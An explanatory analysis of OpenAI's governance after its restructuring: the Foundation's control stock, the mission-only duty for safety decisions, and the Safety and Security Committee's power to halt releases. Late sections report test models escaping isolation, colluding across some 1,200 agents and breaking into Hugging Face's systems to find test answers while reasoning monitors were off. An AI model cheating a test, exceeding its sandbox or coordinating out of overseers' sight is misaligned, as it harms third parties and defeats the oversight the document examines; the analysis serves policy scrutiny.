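Under the California memorandum, only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N stock. The Foundation keeps the right to appoint directors and the six approval rights only as long as it holds that stock. The memorandum does not attach this condition to the committee's power to halt a release, so the committee could in theory keep that power after the Foundation lost control of the company. But the Foundation could then no longer replace directors who withheld information from the committee or ignored the committee's decisions.

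The Foundation's directors would need to explain how giving up control served the mission. A large payment would not be a good enough reason if *Not For Private Gain*'s argument against the 2024 plan is right. The directors would probably also have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. But the memorandum does not forbid them from giving up the stock, and nine of the eleven people who would vote on it are also directors of the company.

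### What a stock market listing could change

Altman said in the autumn of 2025 that a listing was the "most likely path" for OpenAI (PBS). When the company filed its paperwork in June 2026, it said that some of its plans were probably easier to carry out as a private company (Fortune, 2026). In September, OpenAI ruled out a listing that year, citing safety (The National, *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks*, 2026). Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in early November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By 1 December, the expected date was the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026).

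A listing is not one of the six actions that need the Foundation's approval. But companies usually adopt a new certificate when they list, partly because their preferred stock turns into common stock. If the new certificate weakened the Class N stock relative to other shares, it would need the Foundation's approval. Investors can't take away the Foundation's powers, so they would have to persuade its directors to give them up.

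Investors may have some leverage to set conditions, because OpenAI is finding it harder to raise money than it expected. EconoTimes reported that in September OpenAI wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but that it now wants no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. There is no report, however, that investors have asked for changes to the Class N stock, and they may just think the price is too high.

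Bracy belongs to the coalition that petitioned California's attorney general in 2025. The coalition has now asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US share offerings, to make OpenAI disclose how the Foundation's control could hurt shareholders. Bracy wrote that OpenAI would be the first company controlled by a charity to list on a stock exchange, and that its certificate does not define the "safety and security decisions" that the Foundation has authority over. Investors need to know this before they buy, but a prospectus that explained how a charity might sacrifice their profits could also increase the pressure on the Foundation to give up control.

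Investors have often accepted limits on their votes. SoftBank paid its full investment in OpenAI while the nonprofit kept control, and Anthropic listed in November 2026 even though a trust can appoint four of its seven directors. Shareholders in Meta and Alphabet have accepted founders' control for years. Investors have to trust the Foundation more than they would a founder, because a founder usually wants the share price to rise, whereas the Foundation may have a duty to let it fall.

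In September, Not For Private Gain reported that the Foundation still held its Class N stock and that the company had not amended its certificate since the restructuring. It asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's power over directors and the committee's contractual rights would continue after a listing. OpenAI will have to describe its voting arrangements in its prospectus, which US rules require it to publish at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors.

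## The rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions

The Foundation appoints the company's directors, but Delaware law and the company's certificate of incorporation determine their duties. If the law required directors to protect stockholders' money, dismissing them would not help. Not For Private Gain (2025) pointed out before the restructuring that their replacements would have the same duty and face the same facts. OpenAI's certificate therefore changes the duty, but only for decisions about safety and security.

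### The ordinary duty to balance

Directors of a conventional Delaware corporation traditionally have a duty to maximize stockholder value, according to *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013), an introduction by the law firm Akin Gump. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) contrasts this with Vermont law, under which directors serve the vaguer "best interests of the corporation" and have more freedom to spend money on social causes.

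By contrast, under section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, a public benefit corporation's directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

The statute sets no weights for the interests a board must balance, so a board could put either profit or the public benefit first in nearly every decision and still call it balancing. A director satisfies the duty if the decision is informed, disinterested (made without a conflict of interest) and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which excludes only choices that no sensible person would defend. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, so a director with valuable shares can vote for a profitable release and still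 count as disinterested.

### How OpenAI's certificate changes the duty

Under section 141(a) of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter, a corporation's board manages its business unless the law or the certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. OpenAI used this exception to add a rule that its directors consider only the mission in safety and security issues. According to the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), they may not consider "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" in these issues.

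The words "any other interest" exclude more than profit. Employees, business customers and people who live near a data center would count separately under section 365, but in safety decisions they count only as part of humanity.

An investor could argue that the rule is invalid because section 365 requires the board of every public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. Under section 361, the special rules for these corporations prevail over general corporate law, including section 141(a), when the two differ. OpenAI could respond that section 141(a) lets a certificate set the extent to which a board performs duties imposed by "this chapter", which includes section 365. It could also argue that the board still balances interests across the whole business if it gives the mission full weight in one kind of decision and balances in the rest.

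OpenAI's reading seems the better one, and both attorneys general accepted it, but no court has ruled on it. Their acceptance would not make the rule valid if the statute forbade it. Laster, a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, wrote in another case about section 141(a) that when market practice conflicts with a statute, "the statute prevails".

The rule also has a practical gap: as the memorandum describes it, it covers the company's board and the members of the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee but does not mention executives. Not For Private Gain had asked for a certificate under which officers as well as directors owed their main duty to the mission. Sam Altman is a director, so the rule applies to him when he votes on the board, but under the Preparedness Framework he approves releases as chief executive. The directors probably could not approve a policy of putting profit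 ahead of safety, but many decisions never reach them.

### One release under three sets of rules

Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI has finished a model and could release it now or test it for three more months. Releasing it now would earn stockholders an extra $2 billion and give users an extra $4 billion of benefit, beyond what they pay. But the model might help someone cause a disaster that more testing would prevent. The disaster would cost the public $500 billion and reduce the company's value by $50 billion. Evaluators' estimates of its probability range from 0.5% to 2%.

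In a conventional corporation, the directors compare the $2 billion gain with the risk of losing $50 billion. Releasing the model immediately is worthwhile if that risk is below 4%, so they should do it. They may count the public's losses only to the extent that they hurt the company, for example through lawsuits. In practice, a court would probably also accept a delay if the directors explained it as protecting the company's long-term value.

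In an ordinary public benefit corporation, the directors consider all gains and losses, including those of stockholders. If they weigh every dollar equally and compare a $6 billion gain with a possible $550 billion loss, they would accept at most about a 1.1% chance of that loss. But they can choose other weights, and would still release the model at a 2% risk if they gave a stockholder's dollar more than six times the weight of anyone else's. The law would probably protect either decision.

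OpenAI's directors must ignore both the company's $2 billion profit and its possible $50 billion loss. They compare the users' $4 billion gain with the public's possible $500 billion loss, so the highest acceptable risk of that loss is 0.8%.

| | What directors weigh | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional corporation | The company's profit and losses | 4% |
| Ordinary public benefit corporation | The company's profit and losses, users' benefits and the public's losses | 0.8% to 4%, depending on the weights |
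| OpenAI, in safety and security matters | Users' benefits and the public's losses | 0.8% |

The evaluators' estimates lie on both sides of 0.8%. A director should vote for release if they believe the 0.5% estimate and for more testing if they believe the 2% estimate. The mission-only rule does not specify which evaluator to believe or how to vote when a director can't tell. A director who wants the profit may find the lower estimate more convincing, and it would be very hard to prove that this had happened.

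Directors could also bring money back into the decision by treating it as a means to the mission. A director could argue that the extra $2 billion would pay for safety research, or that a delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. OpenAI describes its structure as one in which "the company's mission and commercial success advance together". The rule excludes the stockholders' financial interests, but it does not clearly exclude the company's need for money to pursue its mission. If directors accept this argument whenever someone makes it, the mission-only rule will produce much the same decisions as ordinary balancing. Not For Private Gain therefore proposed that the attorneys general require the committee to write down its reasons for important decisions when it makes them, so that directors would at least have to explain how the money helped the mission.

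### Which decisions the rule covers

By September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interprets "safety and security", according to Not For Private Gain. Under the California memorandum, the rule covers at least everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee do in that role, which includes overseeing safety practices in "model development and deployment". The Delaware Department of Justice describes the rule as covering issues related to OpenAI "and its technology", which is a little broader than California's wording.

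A decision about a launch date is the easiest to classify as a safety decision, because the committee can halt a release. If evaluators ask for two more weeks, the board cannot use a competitor's upcoming launch as a reason to refuse. But when the board decides in January to release a model in June, it also sets the time available for testing, perhaps before anyone has raised a safety concern. OpenAI could call that decision product planning and consider profit in making it.

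The rule should also cover internal use of a model, because the committee's mandate includes development. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of the AI model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the models crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. These were safety decisions, but there is no public evidence that any director took part in them. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the mission-only rule, partly because of this incident. The incident is good evidence of poor safety practice, but it does not show that directors put stockholders' money ahead of the mission.

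The rule is harder to apply to military contracts. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in February 2026, and Not For Private Gain has asked whether the committee reviewed it. The price of such a contract is a business matter. Its terms on surveillance or weapons, and any change to the model's usual safeguards, look like safety matters because they affect how people will use the model and whom it could harm. If the board votes on the contract as a whole, it is unclear whether the directors must ignore the revenue. The natural reading is that they must ignore it when deciding whether the uses are safe enough, but may consider it when choosing among contracts whose uses are safe enough.

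Lobbying is probably the largest gap in the rule. Suppose a state proposes mandatory outside testing of AI models, and OpenAI's directors must decide whether to oppose the bill. The bill is about safety, but lobbying is neither model development nor deployment. Not For Private Gain called it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. If lobbying falls outside the rule, directors can oppose the bill partly to save stockholders money, even though a law that applied to every AI company could matter more to the mission than any one release.

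The company's board presumably decides, at least at first, whether a question is one of safety. The mission-only rule would be stronger if it also applied to that decision, because otherwise directors could let profit influence whether the rule applies. A published definition of a safety question would help, though it would not end disputes. Fried and Reiter describe how the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's gave its independent directors a written list of eleven social priorities. Those directors still relied on the company's social mission when they moved in 2021 to end sales in Israeli-occupied territory, which Fried and Reiter think fell outside the list. Unilever, the owner, could at least use the list to argue this.

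### How the mission can favor a release

The mission-only rule can favor a release that a purely profit-seeking board would refuse, because the mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and an unreleased model benefits few people. If the users in the example gained $30 billion from an earlier release, instead of $4 billion, the highest acceptable risk under the rule would rise from 0.8% to 6%. A conventional corporation would still accept at most 4%, because its directors would count the possible loss to the company and ignore most of the benefit to users.

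This calculation assumes that directors should add up gains and losses across everyone, but "all of humanity" may mean something else. A director could take it to forbid a release that puts some people at serious risk and benefits many others only modestly, or to require that poor countries get access soon. It is also unclear how directors should apply a mission about AGI to a model that falls well short of it. They could consider only how the release affects the path to AGI, but the agreements with the states are clearly meant to have them deal with present harms as well.

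Fried and Reiter argue that nobody can reward directors for pursuing such an open-ended goal, because nobody can measure how well they do it. The usual worry is that directors will give in to investors and do too little for the mission, but Fried and Reiter add that they may do too much, harming both investors and the mission. They cite Altman's dismissal in 2023, a doubtful example because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. Their general point is still right. A committee that held back a useful and fairly safe model for a year could be failing the mission as much as one that released a dangerous model.

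### What happened to the word "safely"

The California memorandum kept the nonprofit's mission as stated in its certificate and required the company to have the same mission. The tax form that omitted "safely" therefore did not change the wording that directors must follow.

In Gioino's transcriptions of OpenAI's filings, the phrase "safely benefits humanity" appears only in the forms for 2022 and 2023, though all the earlier forms mention "safe AI technology". Her article, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (2026), incorrectly reported that the word "safely" had been in every filing before the one for 2024. The 2024 form also dropped the phrase "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had been there since 2016 and is at least as relevant as "safely" to how profit relates to the mission.

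Before the restructuring, the for-profit company's binding operating agreement described the mission as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". The new company's mission leaves out the word "safe". This probably makes little difference, because an AGI that caused a catastrophe would not benefit humanity, and the Delaware Department of Justice describes the mission as including "the safe development and distribution" of AGI. But the new wording would make a risky release slightly easier for a director to defend.

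### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter commits the company to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter says a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within the next two years. The commitment was meant to avoid a race in which nobody had time for safety precautions.

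The promise was easier to enforce before the restructuring. Under the old operating agreement, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles came before profit. The new certificate does not include the promise, and Not For Private Gain concluded that OpenAI would have to add it to make it legally binding. The agreements with the states give the promise some weight. California's memorandum requires the company to publish the Charter and describes it as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment to use those principles, and a lawyer in her office called the Charter one of the "key concessions" the state obtained.

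Even so, OpenAI would have many ways to avoid stopping. It could say that the other project does not share its values, takes too many risks or is not close enough to AGI. It could also cite the Charter's principle of technical leadership to justify continuing. And if the board did not treat the question as a safety matter, the directors could weigh the promise against the loss of most of the company's value. The board should treat it as a safety matter, since the promise exists to prevent a dangerous race. In September 2026 the promise was still in the published Charter, but OpenAI had given little indication of how it would carry it out.

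### Who can sue over the duty

Under section 365, directors of a public benefit corporation owe no duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the public benefit. A person injured by a model may be able to sue the company for the injury, but cannot sue its directors for neglecting the mission. The attorneys general have separate powers over the Foundation and its agreements.

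Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, stockholders can sue over the duty to balance only if they together own at least 2% of the company's shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $17 billion. If the company lists on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million will be enough, and a pension fund or a group of small investors who cared about safety could then bring a case.

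Section 367's ownership threshold applies to suits over "the balancing requirement", but the mission-only rule forbids balancing. A stockholder with a single share might therefore be able to sue over a breach of that rule, subject to the ordinary conditions for suits on a company's behalf. OpenAI would probably answer that the rule only modifies the duty to balance, so the threshold still applies. No court has decided this point.

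Plaintiffs would find it hard to win either way. In a balancing case, they would have to overcome the lenient test in section 365. Delaware companies can also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, and a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the certificate provides otherwise. A director who knowingly considered profit in a safety decision might lose these protections, since that would break the certificate's rule. But plaintiffs would need evidence of the director's reasons, and minutes rarely record that someone voted for a release to please investors. They would also have trouble showing a loss if the release made money.

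Investors might sue for the opposite reason, because a delay had cost them money. The mission-only rule gives directors a strong defense, provided that the delay was a safety decision. Because that term is undefined, investors could argue that the board had labeled an ordinary business choice as a safety decision, which would hurt cautious directors.

The Foundation owns enough shares to sue under section 367 and has the clearest interest in the mission. But nine of its directors also sit on the company's board, so most of the people deciding whether to sue would be potential defendants.

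## How the Safety and Security Committee can stop a model release

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can act before a release without having to prove a breach of duty, whereas a lawsuit over directors' duties usually comes after the harm. By September 2026 OpenAI had not published the two documents that set out the committee's powers in detail, so outsiders know those powers mainly from the agreements with California and Delaware.

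### From an advisory group to an independent committee

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024, shortly after two senior researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of letting safety "take a backseat to shiny products". The committee's members included Altman, board chair Bret Taylor, and several of the company's technical and policy staff, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI board forms Safety and Security Committee* (2024). The members were partly judging their own work, and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board.

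The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices and recommended independent oversight. In September 2024 Altman, Taylor and the staff members left the committee, TIME reported. Zico Kolter, who had joined the board in August, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

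The committee also gained the power to delay launches, according to *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024). But OpenAI wrote in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". This left it unclear whether the committee could delay a release alone.

The 2025 agreements with the states settled that question in the committee's favor and kept the committee at the Foundation when the company got its own board. Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. If nobody has left since, it has five members: Kolter, Christiano, D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. The last three also sit on the company's board.

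### The powers in the California memorandum

Under paragraph 9 of the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the committee can examine how the company develops and deploys models, but this oversight doesn't by itself stop a model's development or release.

The same paragraph requires a contract between the company and the Foundation that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The contract is needed because the company now has its own board, and another corporation's committee can't give that board orders unless the company has agreed to follow them.

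In 2024 the Delaware judge Laster struck down parts of a contract that required a founder's approval for many of a board's decisions. The legislature responded that year with section 122(18) of the state's corporation law, which lets a company promise a stockholder not to take certain actions without the approval of a person or body named in the contract. The Foundation is a stockholder, so its contract with the company should be valid.

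Under paragraph 11, the committee can require "mitigation measures", up to and including halting a model's release. It can do this even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Those thresholds cover only a few extreme dangers. In O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025), Kolter said the committee also deals with matters such as chatbots' effects on mental health. The committee could stop a chatbot that worsened some users' depression, even if it passed every test for catastrophic risk.

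Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair also receives all the safety information that goes to the company's board.

The first unpublished document is the nonprofit board's written consent of 15 September 2024, which granted the committee its authority. The memorandum quotes one phrase from it. The second is the contract between the company and the Foundation, which must both give California's attorney general a copy of the contract and of any material amendments. Not For Private Gain concluded that nobody outside knows what the approval right covers in practice, and pointed out that OpenAI could settle this by publishing the relevant wording. A stock market listing might force OpenAI to do so, because US rules generally require companies to file their important contracts along with the prospectus.

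### The levels of danger in OpenAI's own policy

OpenAI does most of the work on a release before the committee sees it, under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The latest published version is the second, from April 2025. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

The framework deals with "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It tracks three kinds of capability and sets two levels for each.

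| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal |
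| AI self-improvement | Helps each OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Consequence | Tighter security in all three categories; in the first two, safeguards against misuse before an outside release | No further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

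A High model can therefore go on sale if it has the right safeguards. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs safeguards against its own misbehavior before OpenAI uses it widely inside the company. Reaching High in either of the other two categories doesn't trigger that requirement.

### From the first tests to the launch

A new frontier model goes through roughly these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, so that the results reflect what the model can do and not what it is willing to do. For biological weapons, the tests cover five stages, from the idea to the release of the agent.
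2. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different departments, reads the results and judges whether the model has reached High or Critical. It can ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts.
3. If the model has reached a threshold, staff write a second report. It lists the ways in which the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, how well they work and how much risk remains.
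4. The group recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards.
5. Altman, or someone he designates, makes the decision.
6. The company's leaders brief the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee can ask for more information, demand further safeguards or halt the release.

Under the framework, the advisory group can't block or "filibuster" a decision. Altman or his designate appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and can decide without it. The Safety and Security Committee is therefore the first body in the process that management didn't choose and can't overrule.

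The framework gives the committee less power than the California memorandum does. Under the framework, the committee can review management's decisions and demand reports, but "the Board" reverses decisions. The memorandum lets the committee itself halt a release. The memorandum is newer and legally binding, so it should prevail, but an employee who read only the framework would not learn that the committee can stop a launch. Not For Private Gain criticized OpenAI for leaving this text unchanged after the restructuring, although the framework calls for a review at least once a year.

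### When a model reached the Critical level

The framework does not specify what safeguards a Critical model needs. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the second version, OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level.

Astra was the first model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, and on 1 September it confirmed them in *Path to Astra*. It had paused some training and tightened security in August, and it released the model in early September. Not For Private Gain argued that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards when it should have had standards ready.

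OpenAI did not clearly break its own rule. The framework requires a halt until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, but it doesn't require OpenAI to specify them in any particular place, so a blog post could arguably be enough. But safeguards a company writes for a model it already wants to release are a weaker check than safeguards it chose beforehand, and they leave the committee without an agreed standard to hold management to. The committee can still refuse a release, because its authority does not depend on the thresholds, but it has to judge for itself what is safe enough.

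The committee's independence from the thresholds also matters because OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. If management lowered the safeguards under competitive pressure, the committee could still insist on the original ones.

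### The second framework, written for regulators

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI can face penalties under the California law if it breaks this policy.

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage |
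| Risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, loss of control |
| At the most dangerous level | Development halts until OpenAI has specified safeguards | No automatic halt, but no release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers important agents, and any model at the Critical level | Covers them in some cases |
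| Committee's part | Can review decisions and demand reports | Sees material changes to the policy |

Not For Private Gain called the newer policy a watered-down version of the older one and took it as a sign that OpenAI is retreating from its commitments. The group is right that the newer policy is weaker on the halt at the Critical level and on internal use, but the newer policy also covers smaller disasters and more kinds of risk. The two policies differ less on outside testing than the group suggests. It objected that OpenAI only "may" consult outside experts under the newer policy, but the older one promises outside testing only where OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible.

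The new policy doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it announced the new policy. The group argues more persuasively that if only the new policy exposes OpenAI to fines, the company has less to lose from breaking the framework's stricter promises.

The committee's influence over OpenAI's safety rules seems to have shrunk. In September 2024 OpenAI wrote that the committee would approve a new, integrated safety framework. Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, the advisory group recommends changes and management decides on them. Material changes to the Frontier Governance Framework go to the committee "for oversight". The committee's unpublished documents may still give it a right to approve such changes. If they don't, management writes the standards and the committee can object only when it sees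 the results.

### Whether every release needs approval

An approval right could require the company to get the committee's consent before each release, or it could let the company proceed unless the committee objects. If one of the five members were away and the other four split evenly over a model, the company could not release it under the first rule but could under the second.

The phrase "effective approval right" suggests that the company needs consent, and InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that the committee has the final say on new model releases. But the memorandum also calls the right "consistent with current practice" before the restructuring, and OpenAI had said that under that practice the committee was briefed on major releases and could delay them. Kolter told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays" until the company puts certain safeguards in place.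 He also testified in May 2026 about a "final review" of models.

This evidence suggests that the committee reviews every major model before launch and that the company would not release one before the review ended, but it doesn't show that the contract forbids such a release. The evidence is even weaker for smaller releases, such as a new feature or an update to an existing model. An update can matter a great deal if it gives a model new tools or internet access, and management probably makes the first decision about whether a release is major enough to brief the committee.

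### Training runs and internal use

Halting a release does not stop a model that is already running inside the company, where it can still cause harm. During internal tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

The memorandum gives the committee a fairly good claim to authority over internal models. The committee oversees development as well as deployment, and its approval right applies to company actions on safety and security "as described above", which should include development. Paragraph 11 is less clear about whether the committee can stop a training run. It covers mitigation measures "up to and including" halting a release, and the company could argue that stopping training is more drastic than the paragraph allows. The committee could answer that a pause in training is another mitigation measure, but its case would be stronger if the memorandum explicitly mentioned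 training.

In practice, management appears to make these decisions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It does not mention the committee, though the committee may have known about the pauses or asked for them.

Some decisions about training also have to be made too quickly for part-time directors. Under the monitoring rules OpenAI described in August 2026, an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary goes to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A committee could not meet in that time, but it could approve the rules in advance, check afterwards whether staff followed them and decide whether a paused run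 may resume.

OpenAI has since moved toward a process that would suit this kind of oversight. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. By November it was monitoring all internal uses of its models that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). If the committee had to approve the safety documentation for the largest runs, it could stop a dangerous model months before anyone proposed to release it.

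### Whether the full board could overrule the committee

Under section 141(c) of Delaware's corporation law, a board can give a committee nearly all of its powers. The committee has only the powers that the board's resolution or the bylaws give it, and the board can normally take them back with another resolution.

The committee's authority comes from a unanimous written consent of the board. Delaware requires unanimity whenever a board acts in writing without a meeting, so the unanimous vote doesn't make the decision harder to change. At a meeting, a majority of the directors present can normally change an earlier board decision, unless the certificate of incorporation or bylaws require more.

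If five of the Foundation's eleven directors are on the committee, the other six have just enough votes to take away its power, even if everyone attends and the committee's members vote together. Altman is one of the six. If he abstained because the committee had blocked his own decision, the vote would tie at five to five and the committee would keep its power.

The agreements with the states make it difficult for the Foundation's board to openly weaken or overrule the committee. California's memorandum provides that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to halt releases. If the board took that power away, it would breach the memorandum, which neither side can end without the other's written consent. A vote to cancel a single halt would probably breach it too, because a committee that needs the full board's permission cannot "require" anything. The Foundation could claim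 that the board was only correcting a mistake, but a court would have good reason to be skeptical.

The Foundation must also give California's attorney general advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for these changes, though it requires 21 days' notice for a change of control or of the company's mission. A day's notice might be enough, which would leave the state little time to respond before a launch.

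Replacing the committee's members would be easier than taking away their power. California's notice requirement covers the committee's authority but does not mention its membership. The chair must be a Foundation director who is not on the company's board, but the memorandum names Kolter as chair only at the time of the restructuring. The board could make Christiano or a new director chair and fill the other seats with people more willing to approve releases. The Delaware Department of Justice secured advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which is broader and might cover replacing most of the committee.

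Foundation directors owe a duty to the mission, and they would breach that duty if they replaced the committee to release a profitable model sooner. But they could say they had lost confidence in the committee's judgment, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. Giving committee members fixed terms, with removal only for misconduct, would remove much of this risk.

### Is it a real veto?

Legally, the committee has more power over releases than the usual safety committee. It can stop even models that pass all of OpenAI's own tests, two states have made this power a condition of the restructuring, and management has no right of appeal. Kolter has testified that the committee formally requested delays twice, so the power is not purely theoretical. The agreements still matter even though he said earlier that they largely confirmed existing powers, because a board could have quietly withdrawn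 those powers before 2025 and would find that much harder now.

Some people doubt that the directors will use this power when it matters. Nathan Calvin of the AI policy group Encode told O'Brien that the commitments could be "a really big deal" if directors took them seriously, or could be just words on paper. The members have other jobs, and they depend on the company for most of what they know about a model. They also review it near the end of its development, when the company may have promised it to customers and announced a release date. Even a director with serious doubts may then find it easier to ask for a few extra safeguards than to stop the release. Because nobody has publicly defined "safety and security", management could also dispute the committee's right to intervene in anything less obvious than a dangerous launch.

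The committee can influence a release without using its veto. If management knows that the committee will reject a model without a certain safeguard, it will add the safeguard first. A low number of halts therefore would not prove the skeptics right, but a committee that would approve any model would produce the same record. To distinguish between the two, outsiders would need to know what the company changed before launch because of the committee's questions, and OpenAI keeps the committee's proceedings confidential.

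The committee can block major releases, but its power over training and internal use is less certain, and the Foundation's board could weaken the veto by changing the committee's members. One improvement would be to require a recorded committee vote in favor before any major model is released. If the committee already conducts a final review of each major model, this rule would hardly slow the company down. It would also let a committee that is divided or lacks information hold back a model without having to agree on a halt.

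## What the committee has done with its power so far

Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, gave the most detailed public account of how it has used its power when he testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that it had asked many other times for more data before its final review, which also delayed the model while the committee waited. He reported no pushback from the company, according to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript.

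Kolter's testimony leaves out many details. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial live, reported the two requests but no model names, and Not For Private Gain found no details of when or why the committee made them. Any delay could have lasted days or months. When Kolter testified, the committee had been independent of management for about 20 months, and both requests may date from before the restructuring of October 2025. Not For Private Gain nevertheless cites the testimony in rating OpenAI "compliant" with its promise that the committee can halt releases. That rating is a little generous, because a delay in early 2025 would not show how the new structure works.

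There is little reason to doubt Kolter's testimony about the two delays, because he was under oath and several colleagues would have known if he had invented them. OpenAI did have an interest in the testimony, since Musk accused it of abandoning its charitable purpose and evidence of an active safety committee helped its defense.

The lack of pushback may mean that management respects the committee's judgment, or that the committee asks only for delays that management can easily accept. Kolter also spoke of requests, but the memorandum with California lets the committee require a halt. There is no public example of management refusing a request and the committee then forcing it to comply.

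The informal delays may matter more than the formal ones. A director can delay a release by asking for another set of test results, without having to declare the model unsafe or accuse anyone of carelessness.

### The Hugging Face incident

The most serious cases came after Kolter testified. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were looking for the answers to a test they were taking, which measured how well they could carry out cyberattacks with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 agents, or copies of the models working on separate tasks, communicated with each other when they should have been isolated, and about 700 took part in the attack.

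Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible, and wrote that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Not For Private Gain, citing Reuters, wrote that OpenAI took a week to realize its models were behind the attack, and did so only after Hugging Face went public. Both accounts could be true if the security team noticed the activity but did not connect it to Hugging Face.

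Employees made the known decisions before the attack, including those to continue the tests in late June and to resume them in July. The agents had been exchanging messages without permission since 12 May. OpenAI's automated monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about any of this.

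OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). That was twelve days after staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests, and one version of GPT-5.6, called Sol, took part in the attack. If the committee reviewed GPT-5.6 before its release, as it normally does with major models, the warnings were relevant to that review, but the committee could only have considered them if it knew about them. They would not necessarily have justified a delay, because OpenAI later concluded from further tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident.

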